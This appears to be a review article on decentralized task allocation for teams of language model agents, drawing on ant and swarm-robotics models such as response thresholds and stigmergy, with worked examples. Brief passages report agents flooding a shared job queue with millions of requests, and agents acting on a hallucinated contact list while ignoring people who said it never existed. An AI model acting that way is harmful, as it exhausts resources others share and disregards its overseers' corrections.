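# Decentralized task allocation for teams of language model agents

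## How a team of language model agents comes to duplicate or contest work

Task allocation means deciding which member of a team does which task, and when. It is decentralized when no single agent or program assigns all the tasks. Ant colonies divide their work this way, and engineers have tried for more than twenty years to get groups of robots to do the same. People have now begun to put dozens or hundreds of language model agents on one piece of work, and the agents sometimes do the same task twice or undo each other's results.

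A language model is a program that responds to text with text, including computer code. An agent is a language model that can act. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, says that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model reads its instructions, some files and the outcome of its last step. It then chooses an action, such as running code, editing a file or sending a message, receives the result, and repeats the process. Beyond its general training, its only information about the job is what it can read.

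Speed is the main reason to run many agents at once, since a single agent does one thing at a time. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) reports that hundreds of agents produced over a million lines of code for a web browser in about a week. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how sixteen agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux operating system. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. By November teams had grown larger, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

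Using more agents costs more money. In a small test in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), an agent that could call in parallel helpers averaged 95.5 points on ten programming tasks, compared with 90.7 for an agent working alone, but cost 3.1 times as much. The test used one run per task, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Agents also end up working on the same project without anyone having planned a team. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) covers 2,807 software projects and finds that in 40.2 per cent of them, agents had two or more sets of proposed changes open at the same time. These changes may not overlap in content, so the figure only measures how often duplicated or conflicting work was possible.

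### Ten agents and thirty repairs

Suppose the staff of a web shop have filed a list of thirty repair tasks, such as fixing a date that prints wrongly, a total that rounds the wrong way, and a page that crashes on an empty basket. Ten agents, all copies of one model, start work at the same time with the same instruction to fix what is on the list.

The agents share three things. One is the repository, which stores the program's files and the history of every change. Each agent works on a private copy, saves its changes there as commits, and merges them into the common version, often after asking someone to accept them through a pull request.

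The agents also share the task list. In Carlini's project the list was just a folder, and an agent claimed a task by writing a small text file there with the task's name. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control software rejected the claim. Lin's team at first used a single shared file in which each agent looked up what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status.

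Agents also share a budget of money and machine time, which they can exhaust without touching each other's files. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that had to get jobs through a queue of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded the queue with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted. This is destructive competition, in which agents use up a common resource or spend their effort on blocking and undoing one another.

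### Duplicates, collisions and contests

Duplicate work only repeats what a teammate has done or is doing. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes a case in which four agents were working on libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and could see one another's finished attempts and notes. Two of them independently chose the same next step, a check that rejects certain duplicate names. Their attempts entered the log about two minutes apart and earned the same score. Neither attempt was visible when the other agent made its choice, so neither agent had overlooked anything.

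That gap between choosing a task and showing the result exists in any team, but it matters more among copies of one model because they tend to make similar choices. Carlini's agents mostly took up whatever looked like the "next most obvious" problem. When Anthropic started thirty agents at once on building a game, eighteen gave their branch (a separate line of changes) the same name. Getting agents in identical positions to act differently is called symmetry breaking, and it is an old problem in distributed computing. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on this problem. Agents that can message only their neighbours must choose roles so that no two neighbours have the same one.

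In an accidental collision, both pieces of work are wanted, but they are incompatible. For example, one agent in the web shop might change the price function to return cents instead of euros, while another builds an invoice page that expects euros from it. Each change passes its own tests. The two changes have no lines in common, so they merge without a warning, and the shop sends out invoices that are a hundred times too high.

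*Claim Plane* (2026), a July paper on coordinating coding agents, points out that private copies keep agents' edits apart during writing but do not make them compatible. It also distinguishes conflicts discovered once the changes exist from conflicts already present in two agents' plans. The invoice error belongs to both groups. Comparing the two plans would have caught it before either agent wrote any code. The August follow-up, also titled *Claim Plane* (2026), judges a team by whether changes that are each plausible alone remain valid together.

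Contested work begins when two agents pursue incompatible results, so that one's progress undoes the other's. For example, the sales department may ask one agent for prices that include tax, while the accounts department asks another for prices that leave it out. The first agent changes the prices, the second sees them as wrong and corrects them, and the first then checks and finds its change gone. Each is following its principal, the person or organisation whose instructions it carries out. Anthropic has set up a harsher version, in which three agents were each told to move the same program into a different programming language.

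Agents duplicate work or collide mainly because they don't know what their teammates are doing, but they contest work because their aims conflict. Suppose every agent always knew what all its teammates had done and were about to do. Duplicates would mostly stop, since an agent told to clear the list gains nothing by repeating a repair. Collisions would mostly stop too, because the agent building the invoice page would see that prices are now in cents and write its code to match. The tax dispute would go on, and the two agents would know exactly whose work to undo. Full knowledge might still help, because an agent that saw the conflicting orders could stop and ask, but the agent wouldn't know from it which department should win.

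Gradient Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a study for the Australian government, makes much the same distinction between miscoordination among cooperating agents and failures caused by divergent interests. It predicts divergent interests mainly between agents from different organisations, but the web shop example suggests they can also arise between two departments of the same organisation.

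Information about what other agents are doing is of limited use when there is only one task. While the compiler that Carlini's team was building failed hundreds of separate tests, each agent could pick a different one. But compiling the core of Linux was one large task. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents got no further than one would have. Knowing about the others would have prevented the duplicated work but left fifteen agents idle. Carlini created more tasks by having a trusted older compiler handle most of the files in each trial and the new compiler only a random remainder, so that different agents met different bugs.

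### Measuring the waste

Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, defines measures that fit the web shop well. Let C be the number of repairs that the agents complete, counting repeats, D the number of distinct tasks among them, and R the number of rounds, where each agent can finish one task per round. Then

duplicate-work rate = (C − D) / C

distinct tasks per round = D / R

Sarkar calls the second quantity goodput. Sarkar also counts conflicting edits, which are the times one agent's entry in the shared task records replaces a value that another agent had set. The same idea applies to code.

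If the ten agents never choose the same task, they finish ten distinct tasks per round and clear the list in three rounds. If instead three agents fix the date in the first round, two fix the rounding, and the other five each fix a different task, the ten repairs cover seven tasks. The duplicate-work rate for that round is 0.3 and the goodput is 7.

If ten agents each pick one of thirty tasks at random, they will cover 30 × (1 − (29/30)^10), or about 8.6, distinct tasks on average, but the chance that no two pick the same task is only 18 per cent. If all ten take the task at the top of the list, only one repair counts and the other nine are wasted. That is a duplication rate of 0.9, higher than the 0.78 that Sarkar measured among 32 scripted agents with no coordination.

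The duplication rate counts two repairs that overlap by half as fully distinct, and it omits duplicates that agents abandon midway because it includes only finished work. Goodput gives fixing a typing error the same weight as a week-long redesign. The count of conflicting edits does not distinguish accidents from contests, but the pattern of edits may, since an accident tends to overwrite a value once, while a contest switches it back and forth.

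### What swarm robotics was after

Long before language model agents existed, roboticists asked how a group can divide its work with nobody in charge. *Swarm Robotics* (Şahin, 2005) defined the field as the study of how to design large numbers of relatively simple robots so that a desired collective behaviour emerges from their local interactions with each other and their surroundings. The model was social insects, whose colonies work without a central coordinator.

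One motive for decentralizing was to avoid a single point of failure. If a manager assigns every task, all work stops when the manager fails, whereas a swarm that loses a few robots continues more slowly. The swarm robotics overview by IRIDIA, a research laboratory in Brussels, therefore lists dangerous jobs such as clearing mines, where some robots will be lost, among the uses for swarms.

Limits on communication were another motive. Robots in a collapsed building or under water may have no network that reaches them all, and Şahin warned that a channel connecting all the robots would probably not scale. With local sensing, a robot deals with roughly the same number of neighbours whether the swarm has twenty members or two thousand, provided they do not crowd together. The group can therefore grow or shrink during the job. IRIDIA's example is an oil leak, where nobody can predict how many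 robots the cleaning will need.

A design without a manager does not automatically achieve these aims. *Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) says researchers have assumed that robustness and scalability are inherent in swarms, "which is wrong", and says they should state which failures a swarm survives and how many robots can fail before it stops working.

Two differences between robots and language model agents affect how much of this applies to agents. The first is that swarm tasks can often be repeated or divided. When ten ants go to the same food source, each brings back a load, and when ten ants pull at one large piece of prey, their forces add up. A few extra workers therefore do little harm. A software repair needs doing only once, so a second agent that finishes it adds nothing. A method that sends roughly the right number of workers to each kind of job may work well for a swarm but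 still waste much of the web shop's budget.

The other difference is that agents can use language. An ant can signal little more than "more here" or "less here" by laying pheromone, a scent that draws other ants along its path. An agent can write that it tried two repairs for the rounding error, that both broke the tax report, and that the cause is probably in another file. Carlini's agents kept such notes on failed approaches and remaining tasks.

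Text can also mislead agents in ways that a scent cannot. Gradient Institute describes an experiment in which one agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The rest of the team took the file as evidence that the list had been lost and tried to recover it, even though people kept telling them it had never existed.

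Reading is also slow. Rahman, Schranz and Hayat (2025), in *LLM-Powered Swarms*, replaced the simple rules of a flocking simulation with prompts to a language model, and the simulation took roughly 300 times as long. That rules out many real-time uses. The delay matters less for a team whose tasks each take minutes or hours, since a few seconds spent on choosing well add little to the total time.

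### Four ways to divide the work

Swarm robotics offers three methods that need no manager, and the rival view is that a team should have one.

With response thresholds, each task has a stimulus, a number that measures how urgently it needs doing and grows until an agent takes it on. Each agent has its own threshold, the stimulus level at which it becomes likely to take on the task, so some agents respond early and others only once the stimulus has grown.

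Stigmergy is coordination through traces, which are lasting marks that agents leave in a shared environment. Ants leave pheromone, and agents working in a repository leave files, commits or notes on tasks. Later agents use these traces to choose their work. Old traces lose their influence through decay, as pheromone does when it evaporates.

In an auction, agents bid for a task by stating what resources they would need, what the task is worth or how confident they are of finishing it. The best bid wins, under a rule all the agents know beforehand.

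Supporters of a planner want one agent or program to divide the work and assign the parts to the others. In the version Lin describes, planners explore the code and create tasks, while workers concentrate on their own tasks and do not coordinate with each other.

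## The case for response thresholds

Supporters of response thresholds argue that agents can divide work without claiming tasks or telling teammates what they are doing. Each agent only has to compare a task's stimulus with its own threshold. This should be enough to send roughly the right number of agents to each task, replace those that fail, and keep surplus agents from joining.

The idea of response thresholds comes from the study of ants. *The call of duty* (Krieger and Billeter, 2000) gives the example of a dead ant in the nest, whose smell grows stronger the longer it lies there. An ant with a low threshold carries the corpse out early. If no such ant is nearby, the smell keeps growing until an ant with a higher threshold responds.

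### The insect model

In 1996 Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg turned this idea into a mathematical model, with one equation for the worker and one for the task. Let s be the stimulus and θ (theta) the worker's threshold. In the notation of *A Shared Threshold Rule for Ants and Workers* (2026), which applies the model to human labour markets as well, the probability that the worker takes up the task is

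P = s^n / (s^n + θ^n)

The probability is close to 0 when the stimulus is far below the threshold, one half when the two are equal, and close to 1 when the stimulus is far above. A larger exponent n makes the change sharper. With n = 2, a stimulus of twice the threshold gives a probability of 0.8, and a stimulus of half the threshold gives 0.2. With n = 10, the same two cases give 0.999 and 0.001, so the worker behaves almost like a switch.

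The other equation describes the task:

s(t + 1) = s(t) + δ − α × (number at work / N)

Here N is the number of workers, δ is how much the stimulus grows in each period, and α is how much it would fall if everybody worked on the task. The stimulus stops changing when the share of workers on the task equals δ/α. If too few are working, the stimulus rises and more workers start, and if too many are working, it falls and some stop.

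This feedback is the best argument for thresholds. In the web shop, the stimulus could be the number of pull requests waiting for review. Suppose three new ones arrive in each round, and an agent can review one per round. The queue grows when fewer than three agents review and shrinks when more do, so over time an average of three agents will be reviewing. If four of the ten agents crash, the queue gets longer until three of the remaining six are reviewing, without anyone having to notice the crash or reassign agents.

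The feedback fails if there is more work than the team can do. Fontanari, de Oliveira and Campos (2023), in *Evolving division of labor in a response threshold model*, analysed a team with two equally demanding tasks. When demand exceeds the team's capacity, both stimuli rise without limit, so every agent is always ready for either task and chooses between them at random in each period.

### One repair and ten agents

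A repair needs only one worker, unlike a review queue, which can use several. Suppose ten agents look at the wrongly printed date at the same moment, and none can see whether another is about to start. With s = 4, n = 2 and all ten thresholds at 4, each agent responds with probability 16/(16 + 16) = 0.5, so on average five agents start the same repair. The chance that exactly one starts is 10 × 0.5^10, or about 1 per cent.

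If one agent has a threshold of 1 and the other nine have a threshold of 40, the first responds with probability 16/17, or 0.94, and each of the others with probability 16/1616, or about 0.01. Exactly one agent starts the repair about 87 per cent of the time. No agent starts it about 5 per cent of the time, and two or more do in the remaining 8 per cent.

Smaller differences between thresholds don't achieve this. With thresholds spaced evenly from 1 to 10, more than four agents respond on average at s = 4, and exactly one responds only about 1 per cent of the time, as with identical thresholds. Choosing a better common threshold helps more. The best for ten identical agents is 12, which gives each a one-in-ten chance of responding. Even then, exactly one agent responds only 39 per cent of the time, and none respond 35 per cent of the time.

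The stimulus rises from zero, so agents may check the task many times before it reaches 4. When ten agents with thresholds of 4 check at s = 1, each responds with probability 1/17. Usually none of them starts, but when any do, only one starts in three cases out of four. Frequent checks while the stimulus is still low reduce duplicates but add some delay.

This works on two conditions. The agents' random draws must be independent, so copies of one model, which tend to choose alike, would need random numbers from a separate program. The stimulus must also fall as soon as an agent starts the task. In the insect model it does, because the stimulus depends on how many insects are working. But a software bug report stays just as urgent until the bug is fixed, unless the agent that starts on it marks the report as taken.

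The alternative is to make the agents very unequal, giving one agent a low threshold for each repair on the list, which comes close to assigning the work in advance, as a planner would. The other agents still provide a reserve. If the agent with the low threshold has crashed, the stimulus keeps growing, and once it reaches about 11, each check has an even chance of drawing in at least one of the nine agents with thresholds of 40. But the model is better suited to work that a varying number of agents can share. The shop could use it to set how many agents review, test and repair at any time, and use another method to choose which agent fixes the date.

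### How practice makes specialists

The original model does not explain why some workers have lower thresholds than others. Theraulaz, Bonabeau and Deneubourg (1998), in *Response threshold reinforcement and division of labour in insect societies*, added a rule by which identical workers become different. While a worker performs a task, its threshold for that task falls at a learning rate ξ (xi). While it does anything else, the threshold rises at a forgetting rate φ (phi):

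θ → θ − ξΔt while performing the task

θ → θ + φΔt otherwise

A worker that happens to do a task slightly more often becomes more sensitive to it, so it does the task even more often and eventually specializes. In one simulation, five workers shared two tasks and all began with thresholds of 500, on a scale from 1 to 1,000. Small random differences in what they encountered were enough to make them specialize. Three workers ended up spending about 55 per cent of their time on one task and 5 per cent on the other. The other two spent about 80 per cent of their time on the second task and 5 per cent on the first. Each task received the labour of 1.75 full-time workers, although nobody had set the split.

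Specialists form only if workers forget slowly enough. In a simulated colony of 100, with learning and forgetting rates that always added up to 11, every worker became a specialist when the forgetting rate was below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 2, some did. Above 2, workers lost their sensitivity too fast and no specialists formed.

Theraulaz and colleagues also simulated what happens when a colony loses all 50 specialists for one task. The remaining 50 workers began to take over after about 1,700 time steps. If the specialists were away for more than about 3,700 steps, the replacements kept doing the task even after the specialists came back. A team of this kind recovers slowly from losing its specialists, and it may not return to its old division of labor.

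A threshold that falls with practice could also be useful in a software team. An agent that has just fixed the rounding of totals has already read the code that calculates tax, so the next tax repair will take it less work than it would take a teammate. Its lower threshold would steer that repair to it. The advantage lasts only as long as the agent still has those files, or good notes on them, in its context window.

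### Ants and foraging robots

Biologists have found a good deal of evidence for response thresholds in insects. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1998) show that fixed thresholds can reproduce observations Wilson published in 1984. Kang and Theraulaz (2015), in *Dynamical models of task organization in social insect colonies*, list further evidence: workers differ in how strong a stimulus must be before they act, these differences affect which tasks they do, and a stronger stimulus brings in a more diverse set of workers. Experienced workers are also quicker to resume a familiar task, as the learning rule predicts.

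However, thresholds are probably not the whole explanation. Ulrich, Kawakatsu and colleagues found in *Response thresholds alone cannot explain empirical patterns of division of labor* (2021) that the model does not account for everything real colonies do. This matters less to an engineer than to a biologist, because a rule can be useful in a machine even if ants do not rely on it alone.

Krieger and Billeter had teams of three, six, nine and twelve real robots collect food items to maintain the energy store of a shared nest. A robot used little energy when resting in the nest, more when moving, and most when carrying food, so sending every robot out all the time wasted energy. Each robot went out to forage when the nest's energy fell below that robot's own threshold. The robot with the highest threshold left first, and the others followed only if the store kept falling.

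The store stayed stable in the teams of three, six and nine, well above the lowest threshold of any robot. In the teams of twelve it declined steadily, though it never fell below zero. Teams of three and six also did better than a single robot. One threshold per robot was therefore enough to regulate a small team in the noisy conditions of a real experiment, but it did not make every team size work equally well.

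Krieger, Billeter and Keller (2000), in *Ant-like task allocation and recruitment in cooperative robots*, drew the same conclusion about group size. Groups foraged more efficiently than single robots and kept more energy in store, but the benefit shrank as groups grew, most probably because the robots got in each other's way. When the food was clustered, groups did better if robots could communicate by recruiting others to a place they had found than if they used thresholds alone.

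*Adaptive foraging for simulated and real robotic swarms* describes a related trade-off. When a higher threshold makes robots slower to leave the nest, they interfere with each other less, but lower thresholds can help a swarm adapt. A team of language model agents would face the same choice between crowding and slow reactions.

Krieger and Billeter gave their robots different thresholds because individuals with the same threshold, exposed to the same stimulus, switch activity together and regulate it poorly. They did not run a team with equal thresholds for comparison, but a mathematical model by Fontanari and colleagues supports their reasoning. In the model, a team with identical thresholds and very little randomness can fall into a cycle in which everybody works in one period and rests in the next. The average amount of work is still right, so the cycle may be tolerable for reviewing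 pull requests, but it would be a bad way to use a test server that can serve only a few agents at once.

### The price of not communicating

Thresholds were attractive for robots partly because robots may be unable to communicate with each other. *Lower Bounds for Dynamic Distributed Task Allocation* (Su and Wein, 2020) studies how this limitation affects task switching. Every agent in its model knows how many workers each task needs, and each may follow a different rule, but the agents cannot communicate and have no memory. The switching cost is the largest number of agents that may have to change tasks when the need for one worker moves from one task to another.

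Agents that can talk can keep the switching cost to 1, because they can agree on who moves. A short proof from earlier work shows that silent agents cannot always do this. Suppose agents A and B work in a shop with three jobs, and at first reviewing and testing need one worker each.

1. A reviews and B tests.
2. The need moves from testing to repairs. If only one agent may move, B goes to repairs.
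3. The need moves from reviewing to testing, so A goes to testing.
4. The need moves from repairs back to reviewing, so B goes to reviewing.

The shop now has the same needs as it did at the start, but A and B have swapped jobs. This is a contradiction, because an agent without memory always responds to the same needs in the same way. At least one of these changes must therefore make both agents move.

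Su and Wein proved that the cost is at least 3 with three or more agents and five or more tasks, and at least 4 in some cases with an enormous number of tasks. A simple scheme that fills numbered tasks with numbered agents has a cost of at most the number of tasks minus one. These results apply to agents that follow fixed rules and must meet the demand exactly, whereas ants respond with some randomness and meet it only roughly. Su and Wein still think their setting captures the essence of response thresholds.

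Even two or three unnecessary moves can be wasteful, because an agent that changes tasks may have to read a new part of the program and abandon a half-finished repair. Language model agents also have little reason to accept this waste, because they can write to each other. The case for thresholds in software must therefore depend on their simplicity and on the feedback from neglected work.

Another theoretical question is whether a team could find useful thresholds by trial and error. In *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012) simulated colonies that left more offspring when their members did more useful work. Specialists evolved only when the simulation penalised workers for switching tasks, which suggests that specialisation is beneficial only when switching has a penalty.

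Fontanari and colleagues later obtained specialists without any penalty. They started with identical thresholds, changed them slightly at random in each generation, and let only the best group produce the next generation. Even in the least favourable case, when both tasks were equally important, 57 per cent of the workers ended up doing only one task. Under ordinary selection, in which better groups are only more likely to reproduce, the groups barely improved because they differed too little in performance.

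When both tasks were equally important and all thresholds started far below the stimulus, the winning teams consisted entirely of generalists. Teams can specialize without a switching penalty, but a team that tunes its own thresholds may need strong selection and suitable starting values to do so. A designer can avoid this need by setting unequal thresholds by hand.

### Language model agents that may decline to work

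No published experiment seems to have tested language model agents that choose their tasks by explicit response thresholds. The nearest evidence comes from agents that may decide for themselves whether they have anything to add. Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared ways of organising teams of 4 to 256 agents, in more than 20,000 runs with eight language models. The tasks were invented office problems, from a security review to a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the finance chief. A separate language model gave each answer a score between 0.25 and 1, based on accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical use.

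In the best-performing arrangement, which Dochkina calls Sequential, the agents take turns in a fixed order. Each agent reads the finished work of those before it, chooses its own role, and then contributes or abstains. In the Coordinator arrangement, one agent analyses the task and assigns roles to the others, and they all work at the same time. With sixteen agents and 120 tasks per model, the scores on problems with several dependent phases were as follows.

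| Model | Sequential | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.875 | 0.767 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.829 | 0.738 |
| GLM-5 | 0.800 | 0.713 |

The Sequential teams' advantage of 12 to 14 per cent is consistent across the three models. Their agents chose their own roles and could also build on finished contributions, which the coordinator's workers could not see while working in parallel. The comparison does not show how much each difference contributed. It also relies on a language model's marks for written answers, where duplicated work does less harm than it does when two agents rewrite the same function.

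An agent that abstains resembles an ant whose response threshold has not been reached. Agents running on Claude declined to contribute in 8.6 per cent of cases, compared with only 0.8 per cent for agents running on GLM-5. In teams of 256 agents running on GPT-4.1-mini, about 45 per cent chose to abstain on simple tasks. Quality was about the same as with 64 agents, which is consistent with surplus agents abstaining when they aren't needed. But the larger team cost 4.6 times as much. Unlike an ant, which can ignore a smell with almost no effort, a language model agent has to read the situation before it can decline.

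Dochkina writes that less capable models abstain too much and leave parts of the task uncovered, but gives no figure for this. The published abstention rates suggest the opposite for GLM-5, which abstained less than Claude. In a separate test with eight agents, GLM-5 did worse when agents chose their own roles (0.519) than when roles were fixed (0.574), while Claude did slightly better with free choice (0.594 against 0.574). Weaker models may well judge badly when to step in, but it is unclear whether they abstain too often or too seldom.

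The Sequential arrangement differs from a pure threshold rule in three ways. The fixed order comes from outside the team and breaks the symmetry between the agents before any of them chooses. Each agent reads its predecessors' work in full, whereas an ant senses only the strength of a stimulus. An agent that abstains also gets no second chance when the gap becomes more urgent, so the arrangement lacks the feedback that makes thresholds robust.

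An arrangement called Shared was closer to thresholds in one respect, because all the agents decided at once without seeing each other's current choices, though they could consult a record of roles from earlier tasks. In a pilot with eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini, Shared scored 0.503, compared with 0.724 for Sequential and 0.640 for Coordinator. Dochkina attributes the low score to agents duplicating each other's roles, as we would expect from the example of ten equal thresholds. Shared had no stimulus, and its agents were not deliberately made unequal, so the result does not show how a well-designed threshold rule would have done.

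Taking turns is also slow. In a team of sixteen, the last agent waits for fifteen others to finish. The web shop could save time by having its ten agents choose repairs one after another, which takes seconds, and then carry them out in parallel. Each agent would see the others' choices but not their results. Dochkina suggests a different compromise, in which agents work in parallel within small groups and each group reads what the earlier groups have finished.

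*Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on whether language model agents settle into stable roles. In its simulation of village life, 18 agents divided their labour among three kinds of goods for 30 rounds. The agents discussed plans and made proposals, but each decided alone how to spend its time. An agent's skill in producing a good grew with the labour it put in, much as practice lowers a threshold in the insect model. The paper's measure of "division lock-in" rose quickly and levelled off at 0.972 when all agents started with balanced skills, and at 0.985 when different groups started with different strengths.

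These high lock-in scores suggest that the agents' work came to fit their skills, but they do not establish that the agents took on different jobs. Ji and colleagues define lock-in in one place as the match between an agent's skills and its labour, and in another as the match between its skills and its preferences as a consumer. Both versions are cosines, which equal 1 whenever two lists of numbers have the same proportions. An agent with equal skill in all three goods that divides its time equally among them would score 1 on the match with labour without specialising at all. A simpler version of the agents, without the modules for emotion, moral judgement and social identity, scored just as high.

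## The case for coordinating through traces in a shared workspace

Even response thresholds work better for single repairs if agents mark the repairs they have taken on. Stigmergy relies entirely on such marks. Its supporters argue that an agent can tell what to do next from the state of the work, so nobody needs to keep a plan or assign tasks.

In *Stigmergy*, Heylighen describes a trace as both a memory of the work already done and a signal of what still needs doing. In a repository, a failing test shows agents that a function is broken, and when the test later passes, they can tell that someone has repaired it. The agents don't need to know each other, agree on anything or run at the same time. If one drops out, another will eventually find the unfinished work. Heylighen illustrates the alternative, coordinating by a fixed plan, with a joke about two park workers. One digs holes and the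 other fills them in, because both are following the plan even though the colleague who plants the trees is absent.

The method should also scale well. Ten agents that negotiate in pairs have 45 possible conversations, and a thousand have 499,500. Agents that only read and change a shared workspace need none of these conversations, although they must spend time reading.

People already work this way to some extent. In *Work Features to Support Stigmergic Coordination in Distributed Teams*, Crowston, Howison and colleagues (2017) try to explain why open-source programmers scattered around the world rarely discussed their coding tasks. The programmers mostly assigned work to themselves, and when they did discuss it, they often referred directly to the code. Crowston and colleagues suggest that programmers coordinate much of their work through the code itself, provided that others can see each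 contribution, recognise what kind of thing it is and combine it with the rest. They present this as a theory still to be tested, and they expect coordination through the code to complement discussion.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also counts task queues among the traces that language model agents can use. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a team built around such traces. Some agents look for problems and file them as issues, others fix the issues through pull requests, and review agents decide what to merge. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents found such a channel themselves, coordinating through a store that nobody had told them was shared.

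### Termites, wasps and half-built walls

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word stigmergy in 1959 to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) describes how he faced a puzzle, because a colony's work looks coordinated even though each insect seems to work alone. Some biologists had concluded that the colony was a kind of organism with its own laws, and others that observers were only imagining the coordination. Grassé proposed that the insects influence each other through the nest. *Ant algorithms and stigmergy* (Dorigo, Bonabeau and Theraulaz, 2000) quotes the original definition in English as "stimulation of workers by the performance they have achieved".

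Termites build pillars from soil pellets that they soak in pheromone. At first they drop the pellets at random. Once a heap happens to reach a critical size, its scent draws more termites, which add more pellets and make the scent stronger. If there are too few termites, the pheromone evaporates between visits and no pillar forms.

Theraulaz and Bonabeau call this quantitative stigmergy, because the pellets differ only in how much scent they give off, and more scent makes the same action more likely. In qualitative stigmergy, different kinds of trace lead to different actions. Paper wasps, for example, add cells to a comb according to how many walls a site already has. They build with a probability of about 0.55 at sites with three walls and 0.057 at sites with two. They therefore tend to finish one row before starting the next, and the comb grows evenly although no wasp has a plan of it.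 In a simulation where wasps always built at both kinds of site, the comb had lobes and gaps.

Most traces in a software project are qualitative. The label "needs review" on a pull request prompts a review, and the label "tests failing" prompts a repair. A function with a name but no body, much like a half-built wall, prompts someone to finish it.

A misleading trace of this kind can cause duplicate work even with only one worker. A species of solitary mud wasp builds a funnel over its nest in five stages, and each finished stage prompts the next. When an experimenter made a round hole in the neck of a nearly finished funnel, the wasp treated it like the nest hole where building normally begins and built a second funnel on top of the first. Unlike the wasp, a software agent can check a file's history, but an outdated "not started" label could still lead it to write a second invoice page.

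### How a trail gains and loses strength

Engineers have mostly borrowed the quantitative version. Dorigo and colleagues describe Ant System, a program from the early 1990s for finding a short round trip through a list of cities. Simulated ants build complete trips and then lay artificial pheromone on the roads they used. Let τ (tau) be the strength of the trail on one road, ρ (rho) the share that evaporates in each step, and Δτ the new pheromone that the ants lay. After each step,

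τ ← (1 − ρ)τ + Δτ

An ant whose trip has length L adds Q/L to every road on it, where Q is a constant, so shorter trips leave stronger trails. When an ant chooses its next road, the probability that it takes road j is

P(j) = τ_j^α η_j^β / Σ τ_k^α η_k^β

The sum runs over all the roads still open to the ant. η (eta) measures how attractive a road is without any pheromone, and Ant System sets it to 1 divided by the road's length. The exponents α and β set the weights given to the trail and the length. With two roads of equal length and trails of 3 and 1, the ant takes the stronger trail with probability 0.75 if α = 1 and 0.9 if α = 2.

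Evaporation is necessary because the first ants choose almost at random, so their trails carry little information about which roads are good. Dorigo and colleagues found that Ant System could not perform well without evaporation. The best settings in their experiments removed half of every trail in each step.

### The speed of decay

The same formula shows why a fading trace is difficult to use as a claim on a task. With no new pheromone, a trace keeps a fraction (1 − ρ)^t of its strength after t steps, so it halves in ln(1/2)/ln(1 − ρ) steps, or about 6.6 steps at ρ = 0.1.

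Suppose the web shop's agents mark a repair as taken with a trace of strength 1, which loses 10% of its strength every ten minutes (ρ = 0.1). The other agents ignore any trace weaker than 0.25, and this one falls below that level after a little over two hours. If the repair takes four hours, a second agent may start on it when the first is only about halfway through.

Slower decay prevents this but also preserves abandoned claims. At ρ = 0.01 the claim holds for about 23 hours. If the agent crashes five minutes after making it, no other agent takes up the repair until the next day. No single rate suits both cases, because a claim whose owner is working slowly looks the same as one whose owner has crashed.

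The obvious remedy is for a working agent to renew its claim, as it would a lease. Each renewal should reset the trace to 1. If each renewal instead added 1, as pheromone deposits do, the claim's strength would climb towards Δτ/ρ = 10, and after a crash the claim would take almost six hours to lapse instead of two.

Renewing any information the team wants to keep also takes effort. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents a shared text store that decays. The agents had no context from one turn to the next, so if they needed something in the store later, they had to write it again before it faded. In a software team, it would make sense to let claims fade quickly and to keep notes on failed repairs for much longer.

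### Early choices that stick

A strong trail attracts more ants, which make it stronger, so a colony can commit to a poor choice. Dorigo and colleagues describe experiments in which ants could reach food by a bridge with two branches. When the branches were equally long, small chance differences at the start led the colony to settle on one. When one branch was twice as long and both were open from the start, the colony usually settled on the short one because the ants that took it returned first and marked it sooner. But when the experimenters added the short branch 30 minutes after the long one, the colony stayed on the long branch.

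Evaporation doesn't necessarily free the colony from the long branch, because the ants keep renewing the trail they use. If ten ants each lay one unit per step on that branch and ρ is 0.1, its trail settles at a strength of 100. Ignoring branch length, an ant that meets a new branch with a trail of 1 takes it about once in a hundred times if α = 1, and once in ten thousand if α = 2, so the colony needs something that makes at least a few ants explore.

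Code can lock a team into an early choice more firmly than pheromone does, because code does not fade. Suppose the first agent in the web shop stores prices as decimal numbers, which causes small rounding errors. The next nine agents see that convention and sensibly follow it. By the time one of them traces the wrong totals back to it, the convention is in forty files, and changing it is a large job that no single repair justifies. A planner could make the same mistake, but its job would at least include looking at the whole program. In a team that coordinates only through traces, an agent has to leave a trace that marks the convention itself as needing work.

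### Traces that attract and traces that repel

Ant trails bring more workers to a place where workers are already busy. This is useful at a food source, which can occupy many ants, but the web shop needs the opposite for its thirty repairs.

Suppose each of 30 repairs starts with a trace of 1, and agents choose a repair with probability proportional to its trace. An agent then has a 3.3 per cent chance of choosing any given repair. If the agent that takes the date repair adds 1 to that repair's trace, as an ant would, the next agent chooses the same repair with probability 2/31, or 6.5 per cent. If it instead cuts the trace to 0.1, the probability is 0.1/29.1, or 0.3 per cent. Claiming a repair should therefore lower its trace, so that other agents are less likely to duplicate the work.

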